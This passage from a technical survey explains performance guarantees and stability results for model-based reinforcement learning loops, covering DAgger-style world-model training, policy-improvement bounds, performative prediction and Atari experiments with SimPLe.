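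The bound depends on how well $\nu$ covers the places a policy goes. Ross and Bagnell measure this by the largest ratio between the two distributions:

$$c^{\pi} = \max_{s,a}\; \frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{\nu(s,a)}.$$

If 1% of the exploration data come from the right-hand corridor and a policy spends half its time there, its mismatch $c^{\pi}$ is at least 50. The model's average error on a policy's own states and actions is at most $c^{\pi}$ times its average error on the exploration data. Applying the simulation lemma to two policies then gives their first theorem. With rewards between 0 and 1, for any comparison policy $\pi'$,

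$$J(\pi') - J(\hat{\pi}) \;\le\; \varepsilon_{\text{opt}} + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\big(c^{\hat{\pi}} + c^{\pi'}\big)\,\varepsilon_{\nu}.$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\nu}$ is the model's average total variation error on the exploration data, and $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ is how far $\hat{\pi}$ falls short of $\pi'$ inside the model.

No method can avoid $c^{\pi'}$, because no learner can reliably match a policy that spends its time where there are hardly any data. The other mismatch, $c^{\hat{\pi}}$, arises because the model is fitted only once. The designer cannot know it in advance, and training tends to raise it, because a model that overestimates the value of a region with little data leads the policy there. Ross and Bagnell show that the bound is tight, meaning the loss equals it in some environments. For this method the best $\nu$ is often uniform, but then the mismatch grows with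 the number of states and actions. If $\nu$ comes from running an existing policy, $\hat{\pi}$ can be arbitrarily worse than that policy.

### Half exploration, half current policy

Their remedy extends DAgger, a method for imitation learning from Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. A policy that copies an expert makes small mistakes, which lead it into situations the expert never faced, where it makes more. DAgger runs the learned policy, records what the expert would have done in each situation it reaches, and retrains on all the data so far. The version for world models runs as follows:

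1. Train a policy in the current model.
2. Collect real transitions, half of them from states and actions drawn from $\nu$ and half by running the current policy.
3. Update the model with a no-regret rule.
4. After $N$ rounds, keep the best policy of the sequence, or pick one of them at random at the start of each run.

"No-regret" is a term from online learning, and the regret here concerns the model's error, not the policy's return. In each round, the learner chooses a model before seeing the new data, then incurs a loss on that data. A rule for choosing models is no-regret if its average loss over the rounds approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. Refitting to all the data so far is no-regret when the loss is strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped with a single lowest point).

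Let $\bar{\pi}$ be the random pick from the sequence. The second theorem is

$$J(\pi') - J(\bar{\pi}) \;\le\; \bar{\varepsilon}_{\text{opt}} + \frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; c^{\pi'}\,\big(\varepsilon_{\text{class}} + \varepsilon_{\text{learn}}\big).$$

The term $\varepsilon_{\text{class}}$ is the lowest average error that any single model in the class achieves on the data from all rounds, $\varepsilon_{\text{learn}}$ is the no-regret gap, which goes to zero, and $\bar{\varepsilon}_{\text{opt}}$ is the average shortfall of policy training. The best policy in the sequence does at least as well as $\bar{\pi}$. The learned policy's mismatch no longer appears because that policy supplies half the data, so the model's error on the policy's own states is at most twice its error on the mixture.

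The bound for the loop can be much smaller than the bound for a single fit. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ is 90 and the highest possible return is 10. Suppose that policy training is perfect, the average model error is 0.001 in both cases, and the mismatch is 5 for the comparison policy and 200 for the learned one. The bound is then 0.9 for the loop and about 18 for the single fit, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds the highest possible return.

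The exploration distribution $\nu$ still affects the guarantee through $c^{\pi'}$. Ideally $\nu$ covers the states a near-optimal policy would visit, and Ross and Bagnell suggest taking it from expert demonstrations, knowledge of the task or a desired trajectory. The model avoids blind spots under the theorem only because the designer supplies these data.

The theorem also implies that if the loop fails to find a good policy, no model in the class has low error on the collected data, so the designer needs a better model class. After a single fit, by contrast, the policy can be bad even when the training error is low.

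The no-regret algorithms Ross and Bagnell rely on need convex losses, but the loss of a large neural world model is not convex, so repeated refits may never do as well as the best network in hindsight. *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models* (2025) proves that, for a world model updated online, the total excess loss grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, but the proof is for a single matrix of weights. With camera images, two policies rarely produce exactly the same image, so the ratio in $c^{\pi'}$ may be very large or infinite.

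### When exploration data become scarce

An earlier method by Abbeel and Ng collected data from an expert only in the first round, then added data only from the current policy. Ross and Bagnell argue that this method can stall when the model class does not contain the true dynamics. As the policy's own data accumulate, refitting favours models that predict those data well, even though they may predict the expert's data poorly.

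The guarantee weakens as exploration data make up a smaller share of the dataset. If that share is $\alpha$, with $\alpha$ no more than half, their proof gives a factor of $c^{\pi'}/\alpha$ in place of $2c^{\pi'}$. At a share of 1%, the bound is 50 times looser than at an even split.

Suppose the floor-crossing robot, with its straight-line model of reward, has recorded 99,500 crossings, mostly slow, and a human driver who goes fast 90% of the time adds 500. A model refit on all 100,000 still predicts a slightly higher reward for slow crossings, so the robot stays slow, and each further round dilutes the driver's data. If the two sources are weighted equally, the model predicts the highest reward for fast crossings, and the robot speeds up. In this example, the driver's share of the data has to reach only about 0.8% to change the decision, but a fixed number of demonstrations eventually falls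 below any given share as the robot records more crossings.

### The helicopter experiments

Ross and Bagnell tested the method on a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables and 4 controls. The two tasks were hovering with noise and flying a "nose-in funnel", in which the helicopter circles an axis with its nose pointing inwards. The models were linear, and in one version of the hovering task a control delay made it impossible to represent the true dynamics from the current state.

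The experiments used three exploration distributions: noisy points along the desired trajectory, an expert controller, and the expert with noise added to its controls. Each method collected 100 transitions per round for hovering and 500 for the funnel, and the results are averages over 20 repetitions. The loop outperformed the single fit with all three distributions. On each version of hovering, the single fit did well with only one distribution. The loop also ended up better than the expert, because the expert's model was accurate only near the hover position and noise kept pushing the helicopter away from it. Abbeel and Ng's method improved at first and then levelled off, as expected from the argument about scarce exploration data.

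The researchers built their expert from the simulator's true dynamics, so the exploration data were good from the start. The experiments show that the loop tolerates an imperfect $\nu$, but they don't cover the case where nobody knows which states good policies visit.

### Improvement at every step

A guarantee for every round needs a different argument. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Framework for Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantees*, start from a lower bound on the real return,

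$$J(\pi) \;\ge\; \hat{J}(\pi) - D_k(\hat{P},\pi),$$

where $D_k$ is a penalty for model error. It must meet three conditions. The bound holds for every policy close to $\pi_k$, the policy that collected the latest data. The penalty is zero if the model is exact. And the designer can estimate it from the real transitions of $\pi_k$ alone, without running each candidate policy.

In each round, the algorithm chooses the next policy and the next model together, so as to maximise the right-hand side among policies close to $\pi_k$. Writing $\hat{J}_{k+1}$ for the return in the new model, the proof of improvement takes one line:

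$$J(\pi_{k+1}) \;\ge\; \hat{J}_{k+1}(\pi_{k+1}) - D_k(\hat{P}_{k+1},\pi_{k+1}) \;\ge\; J(\pi_k).$$

The first inequality is the lower bound. The second holds because the old policy paired with the true environment was one of the available choices, with zero penalty and value $J(\pi_k)$, so the maximum is at least $J(\pi_k)$. Over many rounds, the return converges to that of a local maximum, a policy that no nearby policy beats, and the robot in the left-hand corridor may already have such a policy.

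The second inequality fails if the model class excludes the true environment, because the joint maximisation then can't pair the old policy with that environment. Neural model classes often exclude it, for example when the next frame depends on something the recent frames don't show. The proof also requires an exact solution to this maximisation, which nobody can guarantee for large networks.

Because the algorithm chooses the model partly to make the return high, it favors the most optimistic model that still fits the data, which encourages exploration without an explicit estimate of uncertainty. But the algorithm Luo and colleagues tested, Stochastic Lower Bound Optimization (SLBO), drops both the optimism and the limit on how far the policy may move. They found that the optimistic part could make training unstable and did not generally help.

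SLBO keeps the penalty for prediction error and alternates between model and policy updates many times within a round. Luo and colleagues think this alternation is why the policy overfits the model less. On five simulated control tasks, SLBO's performance after 1 million real steps was comparable to or better than that of a standard method without a world model after 8 million. However, the theorem does not cover the algorithm used in these experiments.

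### How loose the bounds are

Janner and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same form, $J(\pi) \ge \hat{J}(\pi) - C$. With rewards of at most 1,

$$C = \frac{2\gamma\,(\varepsilon_m + 2\varepsilon_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{4\,\varepsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma}.$$

The model error $\varepsilon_m$ is the total variation distance between the model's predictions and the real transitions, averaged over the states visited by the policy that collected the data, at the time step where this average is largest. The policy change $\varepsilon_\pi$ is the largest total variation distance, over all states, between the new policy's action distribution and the old one's. If the new policy's return in the model improves by more than $C$, its real return must also improve. The table gives $C$ for some plausible values and some very optimistic ones.

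| Discount factor | Model error | Policy change | Gain needed in the model | Highest possible return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 5.8 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 598 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 198 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 59.8 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 6.0 | 100 |

At a discount factor of 0.99, with model error and policy change both at 1%, the bound guarantees improvement only if the policy gains about six times the highest possible return under the model. Even if the policy has not changed, the bound allows a gap between predicted and true return of 198 times the maximum reward per step.

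Janner and colleagues also bound the return for their short rollouts of $k$ steps. Taken literally, the bound is best at $k=0$, which means not using the model. They attribute this to a pessimistic assumption that model error grows with every change in the policy as fast as it possibly could. Since they had measured slower growth, they derived a second bound that uses the model's error under the new policy, $\varepsilon_{m'}$. Its first two terms combine, and the amount subtracted from the return becomes

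$$2\left[\frac{\gamma^{k}\,\varepsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{k\,\varepsilon_{m'}}{1-\gamma}\right].$$

Moving from no rollout to a single step reduces the amount subtracted exactly when $\varepsilon_{m'} < \varepsilon_\pi$, meaning that the model's error on the new policy's behaviour is smaller than the change in the policy. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a policy change of 0.01 and a model error of 0.005, the best rollout length is about 70 steps. The amount subtracted at that length is 169, and the return cannot exceed 100, so the formula still guarantees nothing.

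These bounds explain why short rollouts can be useful, but they don't guarantee the result of any real training run. The second bound also depends on the model's error under the new policy, which can't be measured until that policy has collected data. Janner and colleagues extrapolate this error from earlier measurements, which estimates it but doesn't bound it. The bounds are also less useful for models that predict images, because total variation can be as large for a slightly wrong prediction as for a completely wrong one.

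### A leader and a follower

Rajeswaran, Mordatch and Kumar (2020), in *A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning*, treat the loop as a game. One player chooses the policy to maximise return in the model, and the other chooses the model to minimise prediction error on the data that the policy produces. Suppose the policy is within $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ of the best in the model, and the model's average Kullback-Leibler error on the policy's own data is at most $\varepsilon_{\text{fit}}$. Their theorem then bounds regret, up to constants, by

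$$\varepsilon_{\text{opt}} + \frac{\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{fit}}}}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathrm{TV}\big(d^{\pi^*},\,\hat{d}^{\,\pi^*}\big),$$

where $d^{\pi^*}$ and $\hat{d}^{\,\pi^*}$ are the distributions of states and actions that the best policy visits in reality and in the model.

More computation and more data can shrink the first two terms if the model has enough capacity. The third term remains because the model was trained on the current policy's data and must predict the results of a different policy. When $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{fit}}$ are both zero, the conditions for a self-confirming equilibrium hold, and the third term accounts for the regret that can remain there. Rajeswaran and colleagues summarise their result as showing that the policy is near-optimal at equilibrium, which is true only when the third term is small. They suggest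 starting episodes from a wide range of states to reduce it.

The theorem describes an equilibrium but not how to reach one. If both players update at once, each optimises against an opponent that has already changed. The researchers therefore make one player a leader that changes slowly and the other a follower that adapts almost fully to each change. This setup is called a Stackelberg game.

- **Policy as leader.** The algorithm fits the model closely to the current policy's data, then changes the policy a little.
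- **Model as leader.** The algorithm optimises the policy fully in the current model, then changes the model a little, in practice by training it briefly on all the data so far.

Ross and Bagnell's loop resembles the version with the model as leader. Luo and colleagues' limit on policy change belongs with the other.

On four simulated robot tasks, with five runs each, both versions learned quickly and improved in almost every round. When the policy and the model took small simultaneous steps, learning was much slower and performance fluctuated. When both were fully optimised at the same time, the agent made no consistent progress, since each large policy change moved the agent away from the data the model had been trained on.

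The researchers also changed the task during training. When they altered the length of the robot's forearm, the version with the policy as leader recovered faster because it fits the model to recent data and discards outdated data. When they moved the goals, the version with the model as leader recovered faster because its model was accurate over a wider area.

The practical algorithms simplify the game by dropping the part of the leader's gradient that accounts for how the follower will respond, because it takes a lot of computation. The steady improvement in the plots is therefore an experimental finding. The theorem also requires a nearly optimal policy inside the model, which is hard to achieve or even check for a large world model trained on images.

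### Limiting how far the policy moves

In *Deep SPI* (safe policy improvement), Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) apply the idea of a limited policy change to world models that learn their own compact code for each state. They describe two ways an update can go wrong, one of which is model exploitation in a region the old policy almost never visited.

The other failure occurs when the network gives the same code to situations that need different actions. Suppose two situations look equally good under the old policy, so training on that policy's data doesn't teach the network to tell them apart. A new action earns +2 in the common situation and −20 in the other, which occurs one time in ten. An agent that has tried the action only in the common situation adopts it in both, for an average reward of −0.2.

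The remedy limits the ratio between the new and old probability of every action. The bound on the gap between real and modelled return holds only if the largest ratio stays below $1/\gamma$, nearby codes lead to nearby outcomes, and episodes end. If the model's error on data from the current policy is small, the modelled return is close to the real return for every policy within the limit, and a large enough gain in modelled return means that the real return also increases.

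At $\gamma = 0.99$, the largest permitted ratio is about 1.01, so an action's probability can rise from 50% to at most 50.5% in one update. Raising it from 1% to 50% takes at least 390 updates. The guarantee also multiplies the model's error by a large factor, about 29,900 with a ratio of 1.005 and episodes of 100 steps.

They also prove a stronger theorem, which shows that the return improves at every update and converges to the best possible. It requires finitely many states and actions, exact knowledge of how much better each action is than the policy's average, and data from every state. The last requirement rules out blind spots. An agent that sees the world through a camera meets none of these requirements.

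The practical algorithm encourages the policy to stay within the limit but does not enforce it. In a small maze built around the problem of shared codes, it earned a return of about 8, compared with 4.8 for PPO, a standard method that also discourages large policy changes. It also outperformed PPO on a set of 57 Atari games with random disturbances. But in these tests the policy trained on real transitions, and the world model was used only to improve the code. A simple variant that trains on imagined rollouts learned sensible behaviour in several games. This variant is closest to the feedback loop, and it can use only fresh data because the theory does not cover data from older policies.

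### Planning inside the model

Many agents use a planner as well as a policy network. At each step, the planner samples sequences of actions, scores them in the world model, and executes the start of the best ones. A value network estimates the return beyond the planner's horizon. Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling World-Model Reinforcement Learning Through Diffusion Policy Optimization* that this arrangement loses the guarantee of steady improvement even if the world model is accurate.

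The cause is that the value network learns from the behaviour of one policy, $\beta$, while the planner acts according to another, $\pi$. The planner looks for actions with high estimated value, so it tends to find those that the value network overrates. Cheng and colleagues bound the resulting error in one update of the value estimates by

$$\gamma\,\lVert \hat{Q} \rVert_\infty \sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}_{\max}(\pi\,\|\,\beta)},$$

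where $\lVert \hat{Q} \rVert_\infty$ is the largest estimated value and $\mathrm{KL}_{\max}$ is the largest divergence between the two policies in any state. At a divergence of 0.5, the square root is 1, so the bound permits an error almost as large as the highest value itself. A second bound shows that the real gain from planning is at least the estimated gain, minus one term that grows with the divergence and another that grows with the error in the values.

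Both results show that a guarantee no longer holds when the planner and the network diverge. Neither shows that performance must fall, and a planner may still outperform the network it started from. In measurements averaged over eight tasks, the gap between them stayed large throughout training for TD-MPC2, a widely used agent of this kind. With Cheng and colleagues' method, it approached zero after a million steps.

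The method replaces the planner with a diffusion policy, which starts from random noise and refines it into a sequence of actions, guided by imagined rollouts. A penalty keeps these actions close to the recorded behaviour. In a test on 80 tasks with a fixed dataset, the method scored 75.3 without the penalty, while TD-MPC2 scored 57.1. Much of the method's advantage therefore does not come from the constraint that the theory calls for. A very strong penalty lowered the score below 70.

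*Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) lists four other methods that pull the policy network towards the planner's recorded behaviour. It also cites a finding that longer rollouts bring diminishing gains even when the agent has the true dynamics, which suggests that model error is not the only obstacle.

### Guarantees that include exploration

In most of these results, the designer supplies the exploration or the loop may stop at a local maximum. Other theorems guarantee that the agent explores enough by itself. The classic approach is optimism. The R-MAX algorithm treats every state and action with too little data as if it gave the highest possible reward, so the agent goes there until it has enough data. On the two routes, the robot would assume that B always gives a reward of 2 until it had tried B, say, 50 times, so one early failure would not make it abandon B.

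Ross and Bagnell's comparison for environments with finitely many states shows that R-MAX needs more real transitions than their own method, whose loss also scales with the mismatch $c^{\pi'}$. With 100 states, 4 actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and a target accuracy of 1 on a return of at most 10, the formulas give 40 billion transitions for R-MAX and 400 million for their method, ignoring constants and logarithms. These are worst-case figures, and real environments usually need far fewer. R-MAX also has to keep a table of visit counts for each state, but an agent that sees camera images may never see the same state twice. Rajeswaran and colleagues consider this reliance on tables inadequate for robotics.

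In continuous environments, an estimate of uncertainty replaces the count of visits. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) proves that total regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so average regret goes to zero, even when the model must learn the rewards and safety costs as well as the dynamics. The proof requires calibrated predictions, meaning that the true value lies within the model's margin of error with high probability. The robot world model discussed earlier would not meet this requirement if its ensemble disagreement served as the margin, because that disagreement was smaller than its actual error. *Optimistic World Models* (2026) applies optimism to deep networks.

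Reward-free exploration aims to learn a world model good enough for any later task. The bound behind WAKER applies to this setting, but it becomes a guarantee only if the exploring policy finds the model's largest true error, which ensemble disagreement can't ensure.

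## When repeated retraining settles, and on what

The guarantees in the last section concern the policy. Whether the world model stops changing from one round to the next is a separate question, which research on performative prediction has studied for predictive models of all kinds. Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt started the field in 2020 with *Performative Prediction*, which studies models whose deployment changes the data they are later trained on. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation app. The app predicts the fastest route, many drivers take it, and the route becomes congested. Retraining on the new traffic data produces a different model, which may send drivers elsewhere.

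### The retraining map

Let $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ be the distribution of data that follows the deployment of a model with parameters $\theta$, and let $\ell(z;\theta)$ be the model's loss on a data point $z$. One round of retraining is the map $G$, which turns the deployed parameters $\theta$ into the best fit to the data they cause:

$$G(\theta) \;=\; \arg\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(z;\phi)\big], \qquad z \text{ drawn from } \mathcal{D}(\theta).$$

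A model is performatively stable if this map returns it unchanged, so it is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when every model is scored on the data its own deployment produces. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that neither property implies the other and that stability is much easier to check. Checking stability takes data from a single deployment, whereas checking optimality requires comparing the model with every other model, each scored on the data it would produce.

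Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a unique stable model if

$$\rho = \frac{L\,b}{m} < 1.$$

Here $L$ measures how strongly the data respond to the model, $b$ is the smoothness of the loss (how fast its gradient can change as a data point moves), and $m$ is its curvature. Moving the model by one unit moves the data by at most $L$, which changes the gradient by at most $Lb$. Because the loss has curvature $m$, the best fit then shifts by at most $Lb/m$. Each round therefore multiplies the distance between any two starting models by at most $\rho$.

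### A model that is one number

Suppose the model is a single number $x$ that predicts an average, and deploying it moves the true average to $\rho x + c$. Retraining with squared error then replaces $x$ with $\rho x + c$. The table starts from $x=0$ with $c=1$.

| $\rho$ | Model after rounds 1 to 5 | Stable model, $c/(1-\rho)$ | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.88, 1.94 | 2 | Converges |
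| −1 | 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.5 | Alternates |
| 1.2 | 1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.37, 7.44 | −5 | Diverges |

A stable model exists in all three cases, but retraining reaches it only when $\rho = 0.5$.

The designer can change this behaviour by changing how the model is refit. If every refit uses all the data so far, the loop with $\rho=-1$ settles on 0.5 after two rounds, while the loop with $\rho=1.2$ still diverges, but more slowly. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) adds a penalty of $\delta$ times the squared prediction to the loss, which divides the right-hand side of the map by $1+\delta$. Retraining then converges whenever $|\rho| < 1+\delta$. With $\rho=1.2$ and $\delta=1$ it settles on 1.25, far from −5, the stable model for the original loss. Hardt also shows that three consecutive models are enough to work out $\rho$ and $c$ if the response stays the same. For the models 0, 1 and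 2.2, the second change is 1.2 times the first, so $\rho=1.2$, and the designer can calculate the stable model, −5, without further rounds.

A limit on the model can also make a loop settle. If $x$ must lie between 0 and 10, the loop with $\rho=1.2$ climbs to 10 and stays there. The true average is then 13, but no permitted model fits it better, so the model is performatively stable even though it is wrong.

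### The world model loop as a retraining map

In an agent loop, the model affects the data through the policy. Milosevic, Hinrichs and Scherf (2026), in *Active Inference as a Convex Markov Decision Process*, analyse such a loop for active inference, a theory of behaviour from neuroscience. The agent chooses actions to minimise expected free energy, a quantity that is low when the agent expects outcomes it prefers and spreads its visits over many states. One round of the loop maps a policy to a new policy:

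$$\pi \;\to\; \text{real data } \mathcal{D}(\pi) \;\to\; \text{refitted model } m(\pi) \;\to\; \text{new policy}.$$

If the model is frozen, the planning algorithm provably converges to the best policy for that model, with a shortfall that shrinks in proportion to $1/K$ after $K$ updates. The proof does not apply once the agent refits the model, because the planner's target then changes whenever the policy does.

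For the full loop, Milosevic and colleagues assume that the model and the reward change by at most a constant times the change in what the policy visits. The constant may be large, whereas the convergence condition of Perdomo and colleagues requires a weak response. They then apply Brouwer's theorem, which says that a continuous map from a closed, bounded, convex set to itself has at least one fixed point, a point that it maps to itself. They state that this does not prove that retraining reaches a fixed point or that the model there matches the real environment.

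The theorem is even weaker than that caveat suggests. It covers a loop that takes one planning update between refits. This update multiplies each action's probability by a factor and rescales, so an action with probability zero stays at zero. The proof allows deterministic policies, and every one of them is therefore a fixed point, including one that always drives into a wall. A fixed point of this update need not be the best policy even in its own model. Milosevic and colleagues leave open whether the fixed point is performatively stable.

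The assumption is also hard to meet when the probability of visiting some part of the environment falls to zero. With unlimited data, a robot that takes the right-hand corridor once in a million trips learns it exactly. If it never goes there, it has no data on the corridor and many models fit equally well, so the refitted model can jump when the probability of a visit reaches zero. In that case the theory needs a fixed rule for picking one of the tied models. The paper leaves to later work the question of which model classes satisfy the assumption.

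They name three conditions under which full convergence could hold:

- The model is a table that can represent the true environment.
- The agent infers the state from its observations exactly.
- Every policy the loop deploys covers all the states.

The policy would then change how often each transition appears in the data, but not which transitions appear or what the model converges to. They consider the coverage condition unlikely to hold in complex environments. The drive to spread visits helps, but it doesn't guarantee a minimum amount of data for any state.

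Their experiment with refitting used a grid of 100 cells with slippery movement. One cell in the centre produced observations that the agent could confuse with those of neighbouring cells. The agent had no preferred outcomes, so only the exploration term drove it. It refitted its model after each of 20 rounds, which totalled 2,500 steps. The table gives the average total variation distance between the model's predictions and the true transitions, over five runs.

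| How the agent planned | Final model error |
|---|---|
| Their algorithm, over the whole 25-step episode | 0.126 |
| Plain gradient descent on the same objective | 0.248 |
| Looking 5 steps ahead | 0.252 |
| Looking 3 steps ahead | 0.345 |
| Reward only, which here means random actions | 0.691 |

Planning far ahead halved the error, in line with the results for MAX and Plan2Explore. The test provides little evidence about fixed points because the model was a table, the researchers told the agent how observations depend on states, and the start distribution gave every state a positive probability. The error was also still well above zero when the runs ended.

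### Stable mixtures

Some loops have no stable model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) repeats an example from the 2020 paper in which the model is a number between 0 and 1. The data are always 1 if the model is at most 1/2, and always 0 if it is larger. Retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever, and no model stays the same when retrained on the data it produces.

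One solution is to deploy a mixture, drawing a model at random from a collection each time. A mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data the mixture produces. Farina and Perdomo prove that if a no-regret rule of the kind Ross and Bagnell use produces $T$ models, a uniform mixture of them is stable to within the rule's total regret divided by $T$. Regret is the total excess loss over the best single model in hindsight, so dividing it by $T$ almost gives the mixture's instability, and the sampling noise averages out. The result needs no assumption about how the data respond, because no-regret rules work even against an opponent who chooses the data after seeing the model. It also holds when the data depend on every model deployed so far.

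In the example, refitting to all past data is such a rule. Starting from 0, the successive models are 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5 and so on, and they converge to 1/2. The model 1/2 is not stable by itself, since deploying it produces only 1s, but the mixture of these models produces 1s and 0s about equally often.

Randomising does not remove the need for a convex loss. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, construct a non-convex loss for which every mixture falls short of stability by at least 1/4. Neural world models have non-convex losses, so the theorem does not cover them.

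The second paper also gives a new algorithm that needs fewer deployments, which matters when each one means a round of robot trials. For a model with $d$ parameters, it finds a mixture within $\varepsilon$ of stability in roughly $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ deployments. Ignoring constants, that is about 70 deployments for 10 parameters and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, compared with about a million under the earlier guarantee for convex losses. But the count grows with the size of the model. For a network of 28 million parameters, like the video world model discussed earlier, the formula gives about 190 million deployments at the same $\varepsilon$.

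If $\rho \le 1$, averaging the parameters in such a mixture gives a single stable model. When $\rho$ is well above 1, a single stable model can exist but be computationally intractable to find in the worst case.

### When the environment responds to the policy

Performative reinforcement learning applies these ideas to policies. Deploying a policy changes the environment's rewards and transitions. For example, pedestrians may learn that a delivery robot always stops for them and start stepping in front of it. A policy is stable if it is optimal in the environment that results from deploying it.

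Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, shows that mixtures do not solve the problem in reinforcement learning as they do in prediction. He calls a mixture globally stable if no other policy would have earned a higher return in the environments the mixture caused. Local stability weighs each possible improvement by how often the deployed policies visit the state where it occurs, instead of how often the alternative policy would. Mandal's algorithm reaches local stability without assuming anything about how the environment responds.

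His counterexample is a chain of stages with two actions at each. One action is safe and the other may end the run, and the environment chooses as safe whichever action suits the policy worse. Suppose there are 10 stages, the unsafe action ends the run 20% of the time, and the policies choose almost evenly, so that each action is the safe one throughout half of the runs. A run then survives all the stages with probability $0.9^{10}$, or 35%. The mixture is locally stable because changing the action at one stage leaves the average chance of surviving that stage at 90%. But with the first action chosen at every stage, all of the runs in one half and 11% of those in the other would have survived, or 55% on average.

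Global stability is possible to within a remaining gap of at most $\gamma\varepsilon_P/(1-\gamma)^3$, where $\varepsilon_P$ bounds how far the transition probabilities can move from a fixed reference. At $\gamma=0.99$ the factor is 990,000, so the bound is informative only if $\varepsilon_P$ is below about 0.0001. The algorithm for sampled data also requires the ability to start a run from any state and action, which a physical robot can rarely do.

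### When only the sampling changes

In most agent loops, the policy changes only how often each state and action appears in the data, not the dynamics of the real environment. For example, a floor does not become more slippery because a robot's policy starts to favor it.

One of Hardt's results is that changing how often inputs appear leaves the best fit unchanged, provided that the same inputs keep appearing and the model can fit each one separately. For a world model, the first refit with enough data would then give the true transitions, and later refits would not change them. In the one-number map, this corresponds to $\rho=0$. If some inputs stop appearing, the loop can settle in a self-confirming equilibrium instead.

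If the model cannot fit each input separately, retraining may never settle, even in an unchanging environment. This happens to the earlier robot, whose model predicts reward as a straight line in speed, if slow and fast crossings now earn 1 and medium ones earn 2. The robot uses its preferred speed 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time, and it keeps only the latest data. After a round of mostly slow crossings, the line predicts 1.02 for slow and 1.40 for fast, so the robot switches to fast. After a round of mostly fast crossings, the predictions are reversed and it switches back. It alternates forever and never comes to prefer the medium speed, because a straight line is always highest at one end.

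The theorem on mixtures does apply to this robot, because a linear model with squared error has a convex loss. If the robot refits its model to all its data, the fitted line flattens towards a prediction of 1.05 at every speed. The resulting mixture of slow and fast policies is stable and earns about half of the available reward.

Perdomo and colleagues' convergence condition is harder to use because a tiny change in the model can switch a greedy robot from one route to another. The data then change abruptly, and no finite $L$ exists. A policy whose probabilities vary smoothly with predicted return avoids this abrupt change, but $L$ may still be large.

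Mandal's results can be read in two ways for such a loop, depending on what "environment" means. If it means the real environment, $\varepsilon_P$ is zero and the gap disappears, but only for an algorithm that can test every state and action. If it means the refitted world model, as in Milosevic and colleagues' analysis, the transitions respond to the policy. The model could predict anything for an unvisited corridor, so $\varepsilon_P$ may be at its maximum and the bound on the gap is useless. Local stability is still attainable, but it gives no weight to states that the deployed policies never visit.

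### Settled, accurate where visited, accurate everywhere

A loop has settled when another round of data collection and retraining changes neither the model nor the policy. The examples show that settling implies little about the model's accuracy.

| Loop | Settled | Accurate where the policy goes | Accurate everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that gave up on route B after one failure | Yes | Yes | No |
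| One-number model capped at 10, with $\rho=1.2$ | Yes | No | No |
| Robot that alternates between slow and fast | No | No | No |
| Robot that learns one new room in each round | No | Yes | No |
| Table fitted to ample data on every transition | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A designer can check whether a loop has settled by comparing successive models on a fixed set of inputs. Each round's new transitions test the model only where the current policy goes. Testing its accuracy elsewhere requires transitions the current policy would not have produced, such as expert demonstrations or runs from an exploring policy.

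## Results over repeated rounds in games, simulated control and software tasks

Most of the loops in the last section were small invented examples. Researchers have run real loops for many rounds in video games, physics simulators and software, where another round requires little more than computing time.

### Atari games

Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2019) built SimPLe in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* and gave it about 100,000 real steps, just under two hours of play, on each of 26 games. SimPLe starts with 6,400 random steps, then runs 15 rounds. In each round it refits a video model to the recorded frames, trains the policy in imagined rollouts of about 50 steps that start from recorded frames, and plays another 6,400 real steps with the new policy. The first fit takes 45,000 training steps, and later fits take 15,000 each because they only have to extend the model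 to new situations. Over a whole run the policy takes 15.2 million imagined steps, about 150 for every real one.

On more than half of the games, Rainbow, a strong method without a world model, needed at least twice as much real data as SimPLe to reach the same score. After other researchers tuned Rainbow for small amounts of data, it scored higher than SimPLe on 13 of the 26 games and lower on the other 13.

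SimPLe scored poorly with 20,000 real steps, but almost as well with 50,000 as with 100,000. Its results kept improving up to 500,000 steps, by which point PPO, which trained on real steps, had caught up. Starting PPO from the policy SimPLe had learned in 100,000 steps helped at first but led to lower final scores. The researchers think that policy had too little randomness left to explore.

They also kept the data fixed at 100,000 steps while varying the number of rounds, and concluded that 15 rounds helped. In some games the best score came in an early round, though they note that chance differences between runs may explain this. The video model most often failed by losing small objects that matter, such as the bullets in *Battle Zone*. This is another example of objective mismatch, because a bullet covers very few pixels.

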